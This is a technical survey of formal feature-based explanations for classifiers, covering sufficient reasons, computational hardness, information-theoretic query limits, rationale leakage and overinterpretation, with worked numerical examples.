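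In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to language models. The models had to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request, without seeing the policy. Each request had ten features, and the models could use a tool that checked whether a proposed set of features was sufficient. The deletion algorithm always finds a minimal reason with ten checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 found one in 58% of cases, and in 75% when instructed to remove unnecessary features. The search was easy for the algorithm because the researchers supplied the check. They could compute it exactly because there were only 124,416 possible requests.

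Guaranteeing a classifier's output can require fixing many features. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. A yes on the first adds 1,000 points, a yes on any other adds one, and the classifier outputs 1 if the total is at least 1,250. For an input with every feature set to yes, we must fix 251 features to guarantee the output. But if we fix only the first and set each of the others by a fair coin flip, the output is still 1 with probability above 0.999999.

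This motivates a probabilistic version. If f is the classifier's decision, x the input to explain and z a random input, then S is a δ-sufficient reason if

P(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

With δ below 1, the deletion algorithm can keep features it doesn't need, because fixing another feature may lower the probability. Suppose a program rejects a loan form if exactly one of two boxes is ticked and accepts it otherwise. Applicants tick each box 10% of the time, independently of the other. The form to be explained has both boxes ticked, so the program accepts it. If we fix neither box, a random form has an 82% chance of acceptance. If we fix one box as ticked, the chance falls to 10%, and if we fix both, it is 100%. For δ = 0.8 the empty set is therefore enough, but the deletion algorithm starts with both boxes, cannot remove either one, and returns both.

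### A logic puzzle inside a classifier

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers made of AND, OR and NOT operations, which neural networks can reproduce. Given such a classifier, an input and a number k, the problem is to decide whether any set of at most k features is a δ-sufficient reason when a fair coin flip sets each hidden feature. For any δ that is at least ½ but less than 1, this problem is NP^PP-complete, which means it is among the hardest in the class NP^PP.

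NP contains problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some property. NP^PP covers searches in which checking a single candidate can be as hard as a PP problem. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), researchers assume that NP^PP is much harder than either NP or PP.

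Checking is easy if an approximate answer will do. Running the classifier on 879 random inputs, however many features there are, can distinguish a probability of at least δ from one below δ − 0.05 correctly at least two times in three. Repeating the test makes errors rare.

Finding a small sufficient subset is hard even when one exists. Showing all d features always gives a set at most d times the size of the smallest sufficient one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a factor of d^0.99 unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve.

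The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true, which has no known fast general method. It then builds a classifier that outputs 1 when either the first block of features encodes a setting that makes the formula true, or every feature in a second, much longer block is 1. The input to explain is all 1s. If the formula has a solution, a fairly small set from the first block fixes the output with high probability. If it has none, only the second block can produce a 1, so a sufficient set must include nearly all of that block. Even a rough estimate of the smallest sufficient set's size would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

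Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result. A classifier trained to recognize fraud need not contain such a puzzle, and software often solves practical cases of problems that are hard in general. The theorem rules out a fast method that is guaranteed to work for every classifier, so proving that a fast method works requires restricting the classifier or changing the task.

### Trees and linear models

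The table gives results for three kinds of classifier, mostly as Subercaseaux and colleagues summarize them. Each result concerns a single decision, and in the last column, the hidden features are set by fair coin flips.

| Classifier | Smallest set that guarantees the decision | Smallest set for a probability δ below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | Exact size intractable, but solvable for a threshold near δ |
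| Decision tree | NP-hard | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP; also hard to approximate |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-hard, believed harder than NP | NP^PP-hard; also hard to approximate |

For a decision tree, the features tested along the input's path are always a sufficient reason, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard. Checking a candidate is easy, since one can add up the probabilities of the leaves that give the same decision. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that this reduces the problem from NP^PP to NP. But even if we know that the smallest set has ten features, there is no obvious way to find it other than trying sets of ten.

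Linear models are easier because each feature contributes separately to the total. If each hidden feature is set by a fair coin flip, the best set of k features is the k whose values push the total most strongly towards the decision, so there is only one candidate of each size to check. Computing the exact probability that a candidate preserves the decision is intractable, but sampling gives a good estimate, which is enough unless the probability is almost equal to the threshold. To make such near-ties unlikely, the algorithm of Subercaseaux and colleagues picks a threshold at random from a narrow range around δ. With high probability, it then finds the smallest set for that threshold. They argue that a rejected loan applicant would not mind whether an explanation held for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants.

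This result has limits. A slight change in the threshold can greatly change the size of the smallest set, so the algorithm's answer may differ a lot in size from the smallest set for δ. The ranking argument also requires yes-or-no features that are all equally likely to be "yes". The algorithm can also be slow. With 500 features, a range of δ ± 0.1 and a failure rate of a few per cent, its formula requires more than 100 million samples for each set it checks.

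Fair coins are often a poor model of the hidden features. On a loan form with both annual and monthly income, coin flips would mostly produce impossible combinations. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) instead draws the hidden values from a model of the data. Computing the probability of the same decision is then NP-hard even for naive Bayes, a simple model in which features are independent within each class. The paper therefore uses the classifier's average predicted probability given the selected features, which is easy to compute for several kinds of model and gives a lower bound on the probability of the same decision. If a lender approves applications with a predicted probability of repayment of at least 0.5, and the average prediction given the selected features is 0.9, the chance of approval is at least 80%.

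### Why averaging over inputs helps

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that the search is much easier when the same subset is used for every input and only has to perform well on average. A subset's score is the probability in the definition of a δ-sufficient reason, averaged over all inputs x.

| Boxes shown | Probability for the form with both ticked | Average over all forms |
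|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0.82 | 0.705 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the form with both boxes ticked, showing one box lowers the probability, but the average probability rises with every box shown. Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls, for any classifier and any distribution of inputs.

To see why, group the inputs by the values of their selected features. If a share p of a group is accepted, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Showing another yes-or-no feature splits the group in two. Let q be the share of the group that has the feature, and let p₁ and p₀ be the acceptance rates with and without it. The average score then rises by

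2q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)²,

which cannot be negative. For the first box, this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.9)², or 0.115. Conditional entropy behaves in the same way.

The deletion algorithm therefore works again. If removing any single feature would take the average below δ, removing several at once would too. The algorithm finds a minimal fixed subset in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It also does so for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the average is over a finite data set. In these settings, finding a minimal δ-sufficient reason for one decision remains NP-hard for both trees and neural networks. As before, a minimal subset may not be the smallest, and there can be exponentially many minimal ones.

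A subset that solves the easier task works well on average but may be useless for the applicant who asked for an explanation. With a finite data set, a subset can also get a perfect score just because no two applications share the same values. For example, if all 1,000 applicants in a file have different exact incomes, income alone gets a perfect score even if the classifier ignores it.

### How much the classifier's answers can reveal

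Someone who can only run the classifier and see its output is also limited by how many times they can run it. LIME and KernelSHAP (a common way to compute SHAP scores) work under this limit. They replace the values of random sets of features with a baseline, such as the average, and fit a linear formula to the resulting outputs.

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats this procedure as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the explanation, which in the simplest case is the set of relevant features. Each mask is an input to the channel, the classifier's output is the channel's output, and the explanation method is the decoder. The capacity is the most information that one query can provide. If the explanation's entropy exceeds the capacity times the number of queries, no decoder can recover the explanation reliably, even with unlimited computing time. If the entropy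 per query stays above the capacity as the number of queries grows, the probability of error approaches 1.

If 5 of 100 features are relevant and every set of five is equally likely, the entropy of the relevant set is log₂ C(100,5), or about 26.2 bits. A classifier that answers only yes or no gives at most 1 bit per query, so identifying the set with certainty takes at least 27 queries. Twenty queries can produce only about a million sequences of answers, but there are about 75 million possible sets. Any method limited to 20 queries therefore names the right set at most 1.4% of the time, even if it chooses each mask after seeing the earlier answers.

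A numerical output can provide more information per query. In the paper's linear model with normally distributed importance scores and noise, a query gives ½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance) bits. If the signal's variance is 15 times the noise's, this is 2 bits, and the minimum falls to 14 queries. The minimum also grows slowly with the number of features. Identifying 5 relevant features among 1,000 takes 42.9 bits, less than twice the number needed for 5 among 100.

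Most real classifiers always give the same output for the same masked input, so it is unclear where the noise would come from. Karakaya and Ercetin treat whatever the linear formula fails to capture as random noise and describe the result as a lower bound on capacity, but proving that recovery is impossible requires an upper bound. For a deterministic classifier with numerical outputs, the theorem therefore rules out less than the paper suggests.

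### What standard solvers miss

Karakaya and Ercetin also argue that recovery is possible below capacity, using a decoder that tries every set of k features and keeps the one that best fits the outputs. They tested this in simulations with 12 features, 2 of them relevant, so identifying the right pair among the 66 possible pairs took 6.04 bits. The outputs followed a linear formula with a little noise. The exhaustive decoder switched abruptly from failure to success at about the number of queries where the estimated information reached 6.04 bits. Lasso, a regression method that favours few features and is similar to the one in LIME, needed more queries. Ordinary least squares, which is similar to KernelSHAP, needed the most.

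Lasso often fails between the exhaustive decoder's threshold and its own, even though the outputs contain enough information to identify the features. The simulation favoured both standard methods because the outputs followed a linear formula. Exhaustive search works in this range when there are only 66 pairs to check, but it is infeasible for finding 10 features out of 1,000.

The capacity figure is a poor guide to how many queries are enough, because it also counts information about how important the features are. In this simulation, a query that hides nothing provides 3.8 bits about the total of the two importance scores, but none about which features they belong to.

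Another experiment divided a photograph of an astronaut into segments and used an artificial model whose output depended only on the face. With 300 queries, a linear decoder located the face well when there were far fewer than 150 segments, but its accuracy collapsed as the number of segments approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this collapse to the information limit. However, the decoder estimated a separate score for every segment, and such a method struggles when it has about as many scores to estimate as queries, whatever the channel's capacity. Identifying 10 segments out of 300 would take only about 60 bits, or 0.2 bits per query. A further test with Lasso fits their explanation better, since accuracy dropped once the entropy exceeded the estimated information.

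Linear decoders also have trouble when features interact. In simulations without noise, both Lasso and a dense linear method made errors when the output depended strongly on pairs of features. Parity is an extreme case. Suppose the output is the parity of 5 bits among 100, and each query flips a random half of the bits. No single bit has an effect on average, so a linear fit can't identify the five bits even with unlimited queries. Flipping one bit at a time identifies all five with 101 queries, including one for the original input.

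### Limits on description length

A different group of theorems concerns how short an explanation of a model's whole behaviour can be. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any significantly simpler explanation must differ from the model on some inputs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a model's average prediction loss plus the length of a completely faithful explanation cannot be much less than the average complexity of the correct outputs given the inputs. A model that performs well in a complex environment therefore needs a long explanation. These theorems do not limit how much a subset of features can reveal about the label. For example, a single numerical feature could be sufficient for the label even if the function relating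 them were so complicated that any exact description of it would be very long.

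## Does a subset that predicts the label also reproduce the classifier's decision?

The theorems about searching for subsets mostly concern the classifier's decision, while the limits on information and error concern the true label. A result about one applies to the other only if the classifier's outputs are close enough to the true label probabilities.

### The information gap for a decision

Let f(y|x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class y on the full input x. To treat this output like a label, we can draw a class Ŷ at random with these probabilities. Putting Ŷ in place of Y in the information gap gives

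H(Ŷ|X_S) − H(Ŷ|X) = average over x of D(f(·|x)‖f_S(·|x_S)).

Here f_S(·|x_S) is the classifier's average output over all inputs with the same selected values, weighted by how often each input occurs. The formula no longer contains the true label, so estimating this gap requires no labelled data. The gap is zero only if the classifier gives the same probabilities on every input that shares the selected values.

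If the classifier outputs a single class, the full input determines its decision, so H(Ŷ|X) is zero and the gap is H(Ŷ|X_S), the entropy of the decision given the subset. This gap can be larger than the gap for the label even when the classifier is as good as possible. In the three-bit problem, where c determines whether the label copies a or b, the best classifier outputs the copied bit. Showing only a and c loses 0.266 bits of information about the noisy label but 0.5 bits about this classifier's decision, because half the time the decision is the hidden bit b.

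L2X also targets the decision. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that its training amounts to fitting labels drawn from the fixed classifier.

A subset can be sufficient for the classifier's decision but not for the label, because reducing probabilities to a single class can discard information. Suppose every applicant to a lender has either a 60% or a 90% chance of repaying, and the classifier approves anyone above 50%. It approves everyone, so even the empty subset is sufficient for the decision, but a subset sufficient for the label would have to separate the two groups. If a classifier always picks the truly most probable class, any fixed subset that is sufficient for the label is also sufficient for the decision, because it determines the true probabilities.

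### A classifier that uses the wrong bit

Take again the classifier that always outputs a in the three-bit problem. The table compares the two gaps.

| Selected features | Gap for the label (bits) | Gap for the decision (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, or {c} | 0.531 | 1 |
| {a} | 0.412 | 0 |
| {b} | 0.412 | 1 |
| {a, b} or {a, c} | 0.266 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 0.266 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

When c = 0, the label copies b, so b and c together give the same label probabilities as the full input. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses the term context-specific independence for cases like this, in which a feature adds no information about the label when the other features take particular values. On these inputs, {b, c} is sufficient for the label and {a} for the decision, and the two subsets have no feature in common.

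For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, the classifier outputs 1, although the label is 0 with probability 0.9. Someone who sees only b and c can predict the label as well as someone who sees the full input, but can only guess the classifier's output. The leak-free selector that shows c and the copied bit therefore has no gap for the label but an average gap of 0.5 bits for the decision.

### How far apart can two good predictors be?

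The mismatch arises because this classifier doesn't use information that the label depends on. If the classifier and the subset predictor are both close to the true probabilities, they are also close to each other.

Total variation measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For two classes, it is the difference in the probability of either class. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the KL divergence D, here in nats:

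total variation ≤ √(D/2).

Let D_f be the average divergence of the classifier's output from the true label probabilities, and D_q the same average for a subset predictor q. For each input, the distance between the two outputs is at most the classifier's distance from the truth plus the subset predictor's distance from the truth (the triangle inequality). We can apply Pinsker's inequality to each part and then average over inputs. Since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average,

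average total variation between f and q ≤ √(D_f/2) + √(D_q/2).

If both divergences are 0.02 nats, each square root is 0.1, and the outputs differ by at most 0.2 on average.

For a fixed subset, D_q is the information gap plus the predictor's misfit, so it is small only if the subset is nearly sufficient for the label and the predictor uses it well. Calculating D_f or D_q exactly requires knowing H(Y|X), but neither can exceed the corresponding cross-entropy, so the guarantee holds if both losses are below 0.02 nats on fresh data. Losses this low are realistic only when labels have almost no noise.

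Even when the guarantee holds, the two models may make different decisions. For example, if the label is a fair coin toss whatever the input, a classifier that gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 and a subset predictor that gives it 0.4 each diverge from the true label distribution by just over 0.02 nats. Their outputs differ by 0.2, which is almost the most the bound allows, and they predict opposite classes on every input.

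The error rates of the classifier and the subset predictor limit how often their decisions differ, because at least one model must be wrong whenever they choose different classes. If the classifier is wrong on 3% of inputs and the subset predictor on 5%, they can disagree on at most 8%. Anyone who can run both models can also measure their disagreement on unlabelled inputs.

The total-variation bound also holds for a subset predictor that exploits leakage, so close agreement does not prove that the selected values alone are enough. The bound does not apply to running the original classifier on the subset alone, because a classifier that is accurate on typical inputs may not be accurate on fragments, as *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out.

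### Classifiers that rely on shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data for a reason users would consider irrelevant. Suppose the X-rays of ill patients in a collection, and no others, come from a hospital that prints a marker in the corner. Suppose the lungs also show clearly who is ill. A classifier that uses only the marker and a subset predictor that uses only the lungs both give the right probabilities for every image. Their outputs are identical, so the lung pixels are sufficient for the classifier's decision even though the classifier ignores them.

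The guarantee therefore still holds when the classifier uses the shortcut, because it depends only on the two models' outputs, not on how they compute them. It is weaker if the marker is unreliable. For example, suppose the marker matches the diagnosis 90% of the time and the full image determines the diagnosis with certainty. A classifier that relies on the marker gives the indicated class a probability of 0.9, so its divergence from the truth is 0.325 nats. Even with a perfect lung predictor, the bound allows an average difference of 0.40. The actual average is 0.18, because the outputs differ by 0.1 on the 90% of images where the marker is right and by 0.9 on the 10% where it is wrong.

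Even a classifier that was perfect on the old images may be far from the true probabilities on new images if the hospital stops printing its marker. A small divergence measured on the old images therefore does not guarantee a small divergence on the new ones.

### Removing features without changing the question

The gap for the decision compares the classifier's full output with f_S, its average over inputs that share the selected values. Many explanation methods replace the hidden features in some other way. Covert and colleagues prove that averaging over the conditional distribution of the hidden features given the selected ones is the only choice consistent with the data. This follows from the law of total probability, because the chance of a decision given x_S is the average of its chance over all possible completions of the input, weighted by how likely each completion is given x_S.

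Suppose a loan form lists both annual and monthly income. Half the applicants have a high income, and the classifier approves them based on monthly income alone. The explanation for one approved applicant shows only annual income.

| Replacement for the hidden monthly income | Average approval |
|---|---:|
| Values that occur with this annual income | 100% |
| Values from randomly chosen applicants | 50% |
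| Zero | 0% |

Only the first row gives the probability of approval for applicants with this annual income. Replacing hidden values with those of random applicants would be consistent with the data only if the two incomes were independent. Covert and colleagues note that a fixed default such as zero is consistent only with a distribution in which the features always take that value. Blurring part of an image does not fully remove it, because the blurred pixels still depend on the hidden ones.

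With conditional averaging, the subset's score measures its information about the classifier's output, even if the classifier is poor. The score also measures the subset's information about the label, but only if the classifier outputs the true label probabilities.

One also has to average the full-input predictions' probabilities before computing the entropy. Watson and colleagues show that this differs from averaging the entropies of the individual predictions. For a classifier that outputs a single class, every full-input prediction has zero entropy, so averaging the entropies gives zero for every subset, and even an empty explanation would look sufficient.

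Since the conditional distribution is rarely known, Covert and colleagues suggest training a second model on inputs with randomly hidden features to match the classifier's outputs on the full inputs. They prove that the best such model gives the classifier's average output conditional on the visible features. EVAL-X is trained the same way, but with the labels in place of the classifier's outputs.

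Conditional averaging can make a feature look important even if the classifier never uses it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then computed Shapley values. These score a feature by the average change in output when it is added, across all possible orders of adding the features. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but it received credit under conditional averaging because it is correlated with the inputs. It received none under the interventional approach, which samples hidden features independently of the shown ones.

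"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argued that the choice between interventional and conditional averaging depends on the purpose. In one example, loan applicants could set their highest-ranked features to the average value. Their predicted risk of default fell much further when interventional scores determined the ranking. This had to happen because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average. In another example, the aim was to learn which genes affected a drug response, simulated to depend on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 from a sparse linear model, which had kept only some of the genes in each correlated group.

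Papers still disagree on whether to use the interventional or the conditional approach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the interventional approach as natural for debugging a model and the conditional approach as natural for measuring predictive importance in the observed data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses independent replacement by default and tests conditional replacement separately. Conditional averaging is the right way to calculate whether a subset predicts the decision on real inputs, but it does not identify which features are in the classifier's formula.

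Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give conditions under which a function ignores a feature exactly when that feature adds no label information to the rest. The main conditions are that the label equals the function's output, with no noise, and that the other features do not determine the feature in question. The result also needs some regularity conditions on how the features and the function vary. The loan form violates the second main condition because annual income determines monthly income. Monthly income therefore adds no label information to annual income, even if a perfect classifier relies on it.

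### A theorem about alignment

In rationalization, the predictor is itself the classifier and sees only the selected words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, found that it often would not make the same decision on the full text. A predictor trained in the standard way on hotel reviews did well with its own rationales, but when given full reviews, it recognized only 1% of the positive ones about service and none of those about cleanliness.

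Their method, DAR, first trains a separate predictor on full texts and freezes it. The selector must then choose words from which both the frozen predictor and the ordinary one can recover the label. The paper's alignment theorem states that if all the prediction losses reach their optimum, the ordinary predictor gives the same output for the rationale Z as for the full text X, and both outputs equal the true probabilities P(Y|X).

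An optimal predictor trained on full texts outputs P(Y|X), and the proof assumes that an optimal predictor working from the rationale does too. But the best prediction from a rationale is P(Y|Z), which equals P(Y|X) on every input only if the rationale is already sufficient for the label. If a length limit rules out every sufficient rationale, training can still reach its lowest possible loss, but the two distributions will differ. In the three-bit problem, a predictor can be at most 70% confident when a leak-free selector shows it only one bit, compared with 90% when it sees the full input. So the theorem assumes that the rationale is sufficient and does not prove that DAR finds a sufficient one.

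The last step has another gap because it draws a conclusion about the ordinary predictor's output on full texts, which none of the losses constrains. The earlier steps compare that predictor's output on rationales with the frozen predictor's output on full texts. A predictor could match P(Y|X) on every rationale and still give arbitrary outputs on full texts it has never seen.

The evidence for alignment is therefore experimental. With DAR, the ordinary predictor classified full texts well in most cases, although it had trained only on rationales. Liu and colleagues also ran a stress test on beer reviews. They first trained the selector to signal the class by whether it selected the first word. In the hardest version, standard training reached 87.6% accuracy, but its overlap with human-marked words had an F1 score of only 8.8 out of 100. DAR reached 78.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 49.7.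 DAR relied less on the first-word code, probably because its frozen predictor had never learned it. The models were small recurrent networks, and the test covered only one aspect of the reviews.

### Explainable tasks and explainable classifiers

Zheng and colleagues treat the label and the classifier's decision as separate targets and prove how they are related. Their inputs are graphs, such as molecules, and an explanation function picks a subgraph of each. They call a classification task (s, κ)-explainable if some explanation function meets two conditions. The subgraphs it picks must have at most s edges on average. Among graphs that contain a given subgraph, the rest of the graph must also provide at most κ further information about the label, averaged over the subgraphs picked. A classifier is (s, ζ)-explainable if the same conditions hold with its output in place of the label and ζ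 in place of κ.

A subgraph that predicts the label need not reproduce the classifier's decision, or vice versa. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly explainable on any task, because an empty subgraph is enough to reproduce its decision. Even when a small subgraph predicts the label, a classifier can ignore it and compute something complicated from the remaining edges.

The theorem that connects them requires the explanation function to be consistent, which means that if the subgraph it returns for one graph also occurs in another, it must return the same subgraph for both. For a deterministic selector, this corresponds to the leak-free condition. Zheng and colleagues report that the known explanations in four standard data sets satisfy it. The requirement is strict for graphs, though. A function that returns the empty subgraph for molecules without a certain group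 must return it for every molecule, because the empty graph is part of every graph.

The first half of the theorem goes from the classifier to the task. If a classifier with error rate ε is (s, ζ)-explainable by a consistent function, the task is (s, κ′)-explainable with

κ′ ≤ ζ + h(ε) + ε·log₂(K − 1),

where K is the number of classes. To prove this, imagine telling someone who has the subgraph what the classifier decided. The rest of the graph gives at most ζ bits about that decision. Once they know the decision, their remaining uncertainty about the label is at most the amount in Fano's inequality. For a two-class classifier with 1% error and a subset that fully determines its decision, the subset loses at most 0.081 bits of label information.

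This bound is loose when labels are noisy, because label noise counts as classifier error. In the three-bit problem, the classifier that outputs a has an error rate of 30%, so the bound for the subset {a} is 0.881 bits. The proof drops the term H(Y|X), which can be subtracted from the right-hand side. Here that leaves 0.881 − 0.469 = 0.412 bits, which equals the true gap.

The second half of the result covers tasks with two classes. If such a task is explainable and its Bayes error is small, any classifier whose error is close to the Bayes error is also explainable, with subgraphs of the same size. The allowed loss of information about the decision goes to zero as κ, the Bayes error and the classifier's excess error all go to zero.

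The formula for that loss is complicated, but adding error rates gives a simpler limit. If the classifier is wrong on 3% of inputs and the best guess from the subset is wrong on 5%, the guess differs from the classifier's decision on at most 8%. By Fano's inequality, the gap for the decision is at most h(0.08), or 0.40 bits. Label noise weakens this limit too. In the three-bit problem, the guess from c and the copied bit is wrong 10% of the time, and the classifier that outputs a is wrong 30% of the time. Adding these rates allows disagreement on up to 40% of inputs and a gap of up to 0.97 bits, but the two disagree on only 25% and the gap is 0.5 bits.

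## Does a subset that reproduces the decision show how the classifier reached it?

In the X-ray example, the lung pixels were sufficient for the classifier's decision even though it used only the hospital's marker. This could happen because the classifier received the whole image. The case for faithfulness is stronger when a system consists of a selector and a predictor, as in rationalization, because the predictor receives only the selected words and cannot have used any others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, report that researchers accept such a rationale as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. Someone who disputes a verdict could then point to an important word that the system did not select, or argue that the selected words do not support the verdict.

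The argument is sound for the predictor. But the selector is also part of the system, and it read the whole text.

### Reasons that stay inside the selector

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) start with an ordinary classifier that reads whole reviews. They add a selector that shows a predictor only the first word of a review if the classifier's verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative. Once trained on these words, the predictor can match the classifier's accuracy because the number of words reveals the verdict, but the words themselves don't explain how the classifier reached it.

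That code would be obvious to anyone, so they also describe a disguised form of prediction-based leakage, in which the selector shows the three words that most strongly suggest the verdict. A single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and this selector. Its rationales would look sensible but would explain no more than the original classifier's verdict alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg show how this could conceal a prejudice. In an invented review, the reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". The selector can use "Iran" to reach its verdict and show only "disappointed". As in the earlier example of "terrible", the choice of word reveals the verdict. A reader would think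 the system had made an innocent mistake about one word.

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a system's decisions from its masks alone. For the original 2016 design, the network was right 69.1% of the time on long film reviews and 59.7% on single sentences, where guessing gives 50%. For FRESH, it was right 54.2% and 52.2% of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg note that these results do not prove the predictor used the mask. The results also don't prove leakage, since the mask may only repeat information that the selected words already carry.

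Zheng, Booth and colleagues tested whether people could understand a selector from its behaviour. They trained two systems to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They then replaced one word at a time with a synonym, such as "author" for "writer", and kept the cases in which the predicted grade stayed the same. In a check of 100 replacements, people judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that in all 91 the same rationale would still support the grade. But 33.5% of replacements changed which words the more accurate system selected, and 22.6% changed which words the other selected. In the more accurate system, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced.

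Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten of a system's selections and tried to match further selections to the original or the altered sentence. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, and guessing would give about 40. With so few judgements, the study cannot rule out that the students partly understood how the system made its selections. Instability alone also does not make a selection unfaithful, because a sentence may contain several equally good rationales and a small edit can change which one the system selects.

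A leak-free selector answers part of the objection. SUWR chooses each feature using only values that stay visible, so it would have to show "Iran" to use it, and replacing a hidden word could not change the probability that SUWR makes the same selection. The claim that nothing outside the selection affected the output then holds for the whole system, including the selector. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a rationale could serve as an honest summary only if the selector had no access to the task, and in 2020 they knew of no such model. SUWR does have access to the task, but every value it uses stays visible.

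Even then, the reader does not learn what the system did with the visible values. If it shows a = 1 and b = 1 in the three-bit problem and outputs 1, it may have copied a, copied b or checked that the two agree.

### One sufficient subset among several

A single decision may have more than one sufficient subset, as with the orchid classifier. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches for minimal sets of image regions that keep at least 90% of the classifier's original score when the rest is blurred, and notes that one image often has several such sets. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a basket of strawberries, where the smallest sufficient mask tends to keep only one or a few strawberries because these are enough to preserve the output. The paper rightly attributes this to the search for sufficiency. A reader who took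 the mask as a record of what the classifier used would wrongly conclude that the other strawberries had no influence.

Necessity is a separate demand, which concerns what happens when the subset is removed. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both properties through the classifier's average output when some features keep their values and a reference distribution supplies the others. A subset is sufficient if fixing it brings this average close to the original output. It is necessary if fixing only the other features leaves the average close to its baseline, the value when no feature is fixed. The paper combines the two distances as

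α × (distance from the original output) + (1 − α) × (distance from the baseline),

and looks for the subset of limited size that minimizes the total. Setting α to 1 demands only sufficiency, setting it to 0 demands only necessity, and values in between trade one against the other. If the total is ε at α = ½, the subset misses each requirement by at most 2ε.

Suppose two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the classifier outputs the first. The table gives the two distances for an input where both features are 1. A hidden feature always matches the visible one under realistic replacement, but may differ from it under independent replacement.

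| Selected | Realistic: sufficiency distance | Realistic: necessity distance | Independent: sufficiency distance | Independent: necessity distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First feature | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second feature | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With realistic replacement, either feature is sufficient and neither is necessary. Requiring necessity as well leads to selecting both features, even though the classifier ignores the second. Independent replacement identifies the first feature as the one the classifier used, but it requires running the classifier on inputs that never occur.

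Necessity is more helpful when the classifier responds to several pieces of evidence. One network in the 2024 paper detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans shown, the sufficient subsets covered one or two of the haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary subsets included at least part of every one. For a network that detects smiles, the mouth was sufficient. When the researchers kept the rest of the face and generated new mouths to fit, the new faces still smiled, because the eyes and dimples indicated a smile. The necessary subset included the eyes and dimples as well as the mouth, and when the researchers regenerated the whole subset, half the faces no longer smiled.

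A measure that requires both sufficiency and necessity can therefore reject a sufficient subset. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) scores explanations of graph classifiers by the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero. It proves that a minimal subgraph that determines the class can score zero. For example, if a classifier checks for at least one red node and a graph contains two, either node guarantees the decision, but removing one does not change it.

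### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that a sufficient subset may contain nothing a person would recognize. They took the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence in its predicted class. One network classified 95.2% of the full images correctly, and 94.8% of the images with only 5% of their pixels left. It did no better than chance when the 5% was picked at random. Four people shown only the selected pixels classified 19.2% of the images correctly, compared with about 94% for people shown full images.

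On ImageNet, the sufficient pixels often lay outside the object. For a traffic light they were in the sky, and for a pizza they followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it.

Carter and colleagues argue that if a classifier relies on such pixels, a faithful method should show them, and that a method biased towards sensible-looking features would mislead its users. They are right, but these experiments are weak evidence about what the network relied on in the full image, because heavily masked images are unfamiliar to it. The subsets were also specific to one network, and other networks, including one of the same design trained again, classified only 26–29% of them correctly. Two search methods found different sufficient pixels for the same kind of network.

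New networks trained on only the selected 5% of pixels reached 95.0% accuracy, which Carter and colleagues took as proof that these pixels contain a real signal about the label. The pixels' positions may also have revealed the label, because the first network's prediction from the whole image guided the selection. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels, where positions could not have helped, reached 51%.

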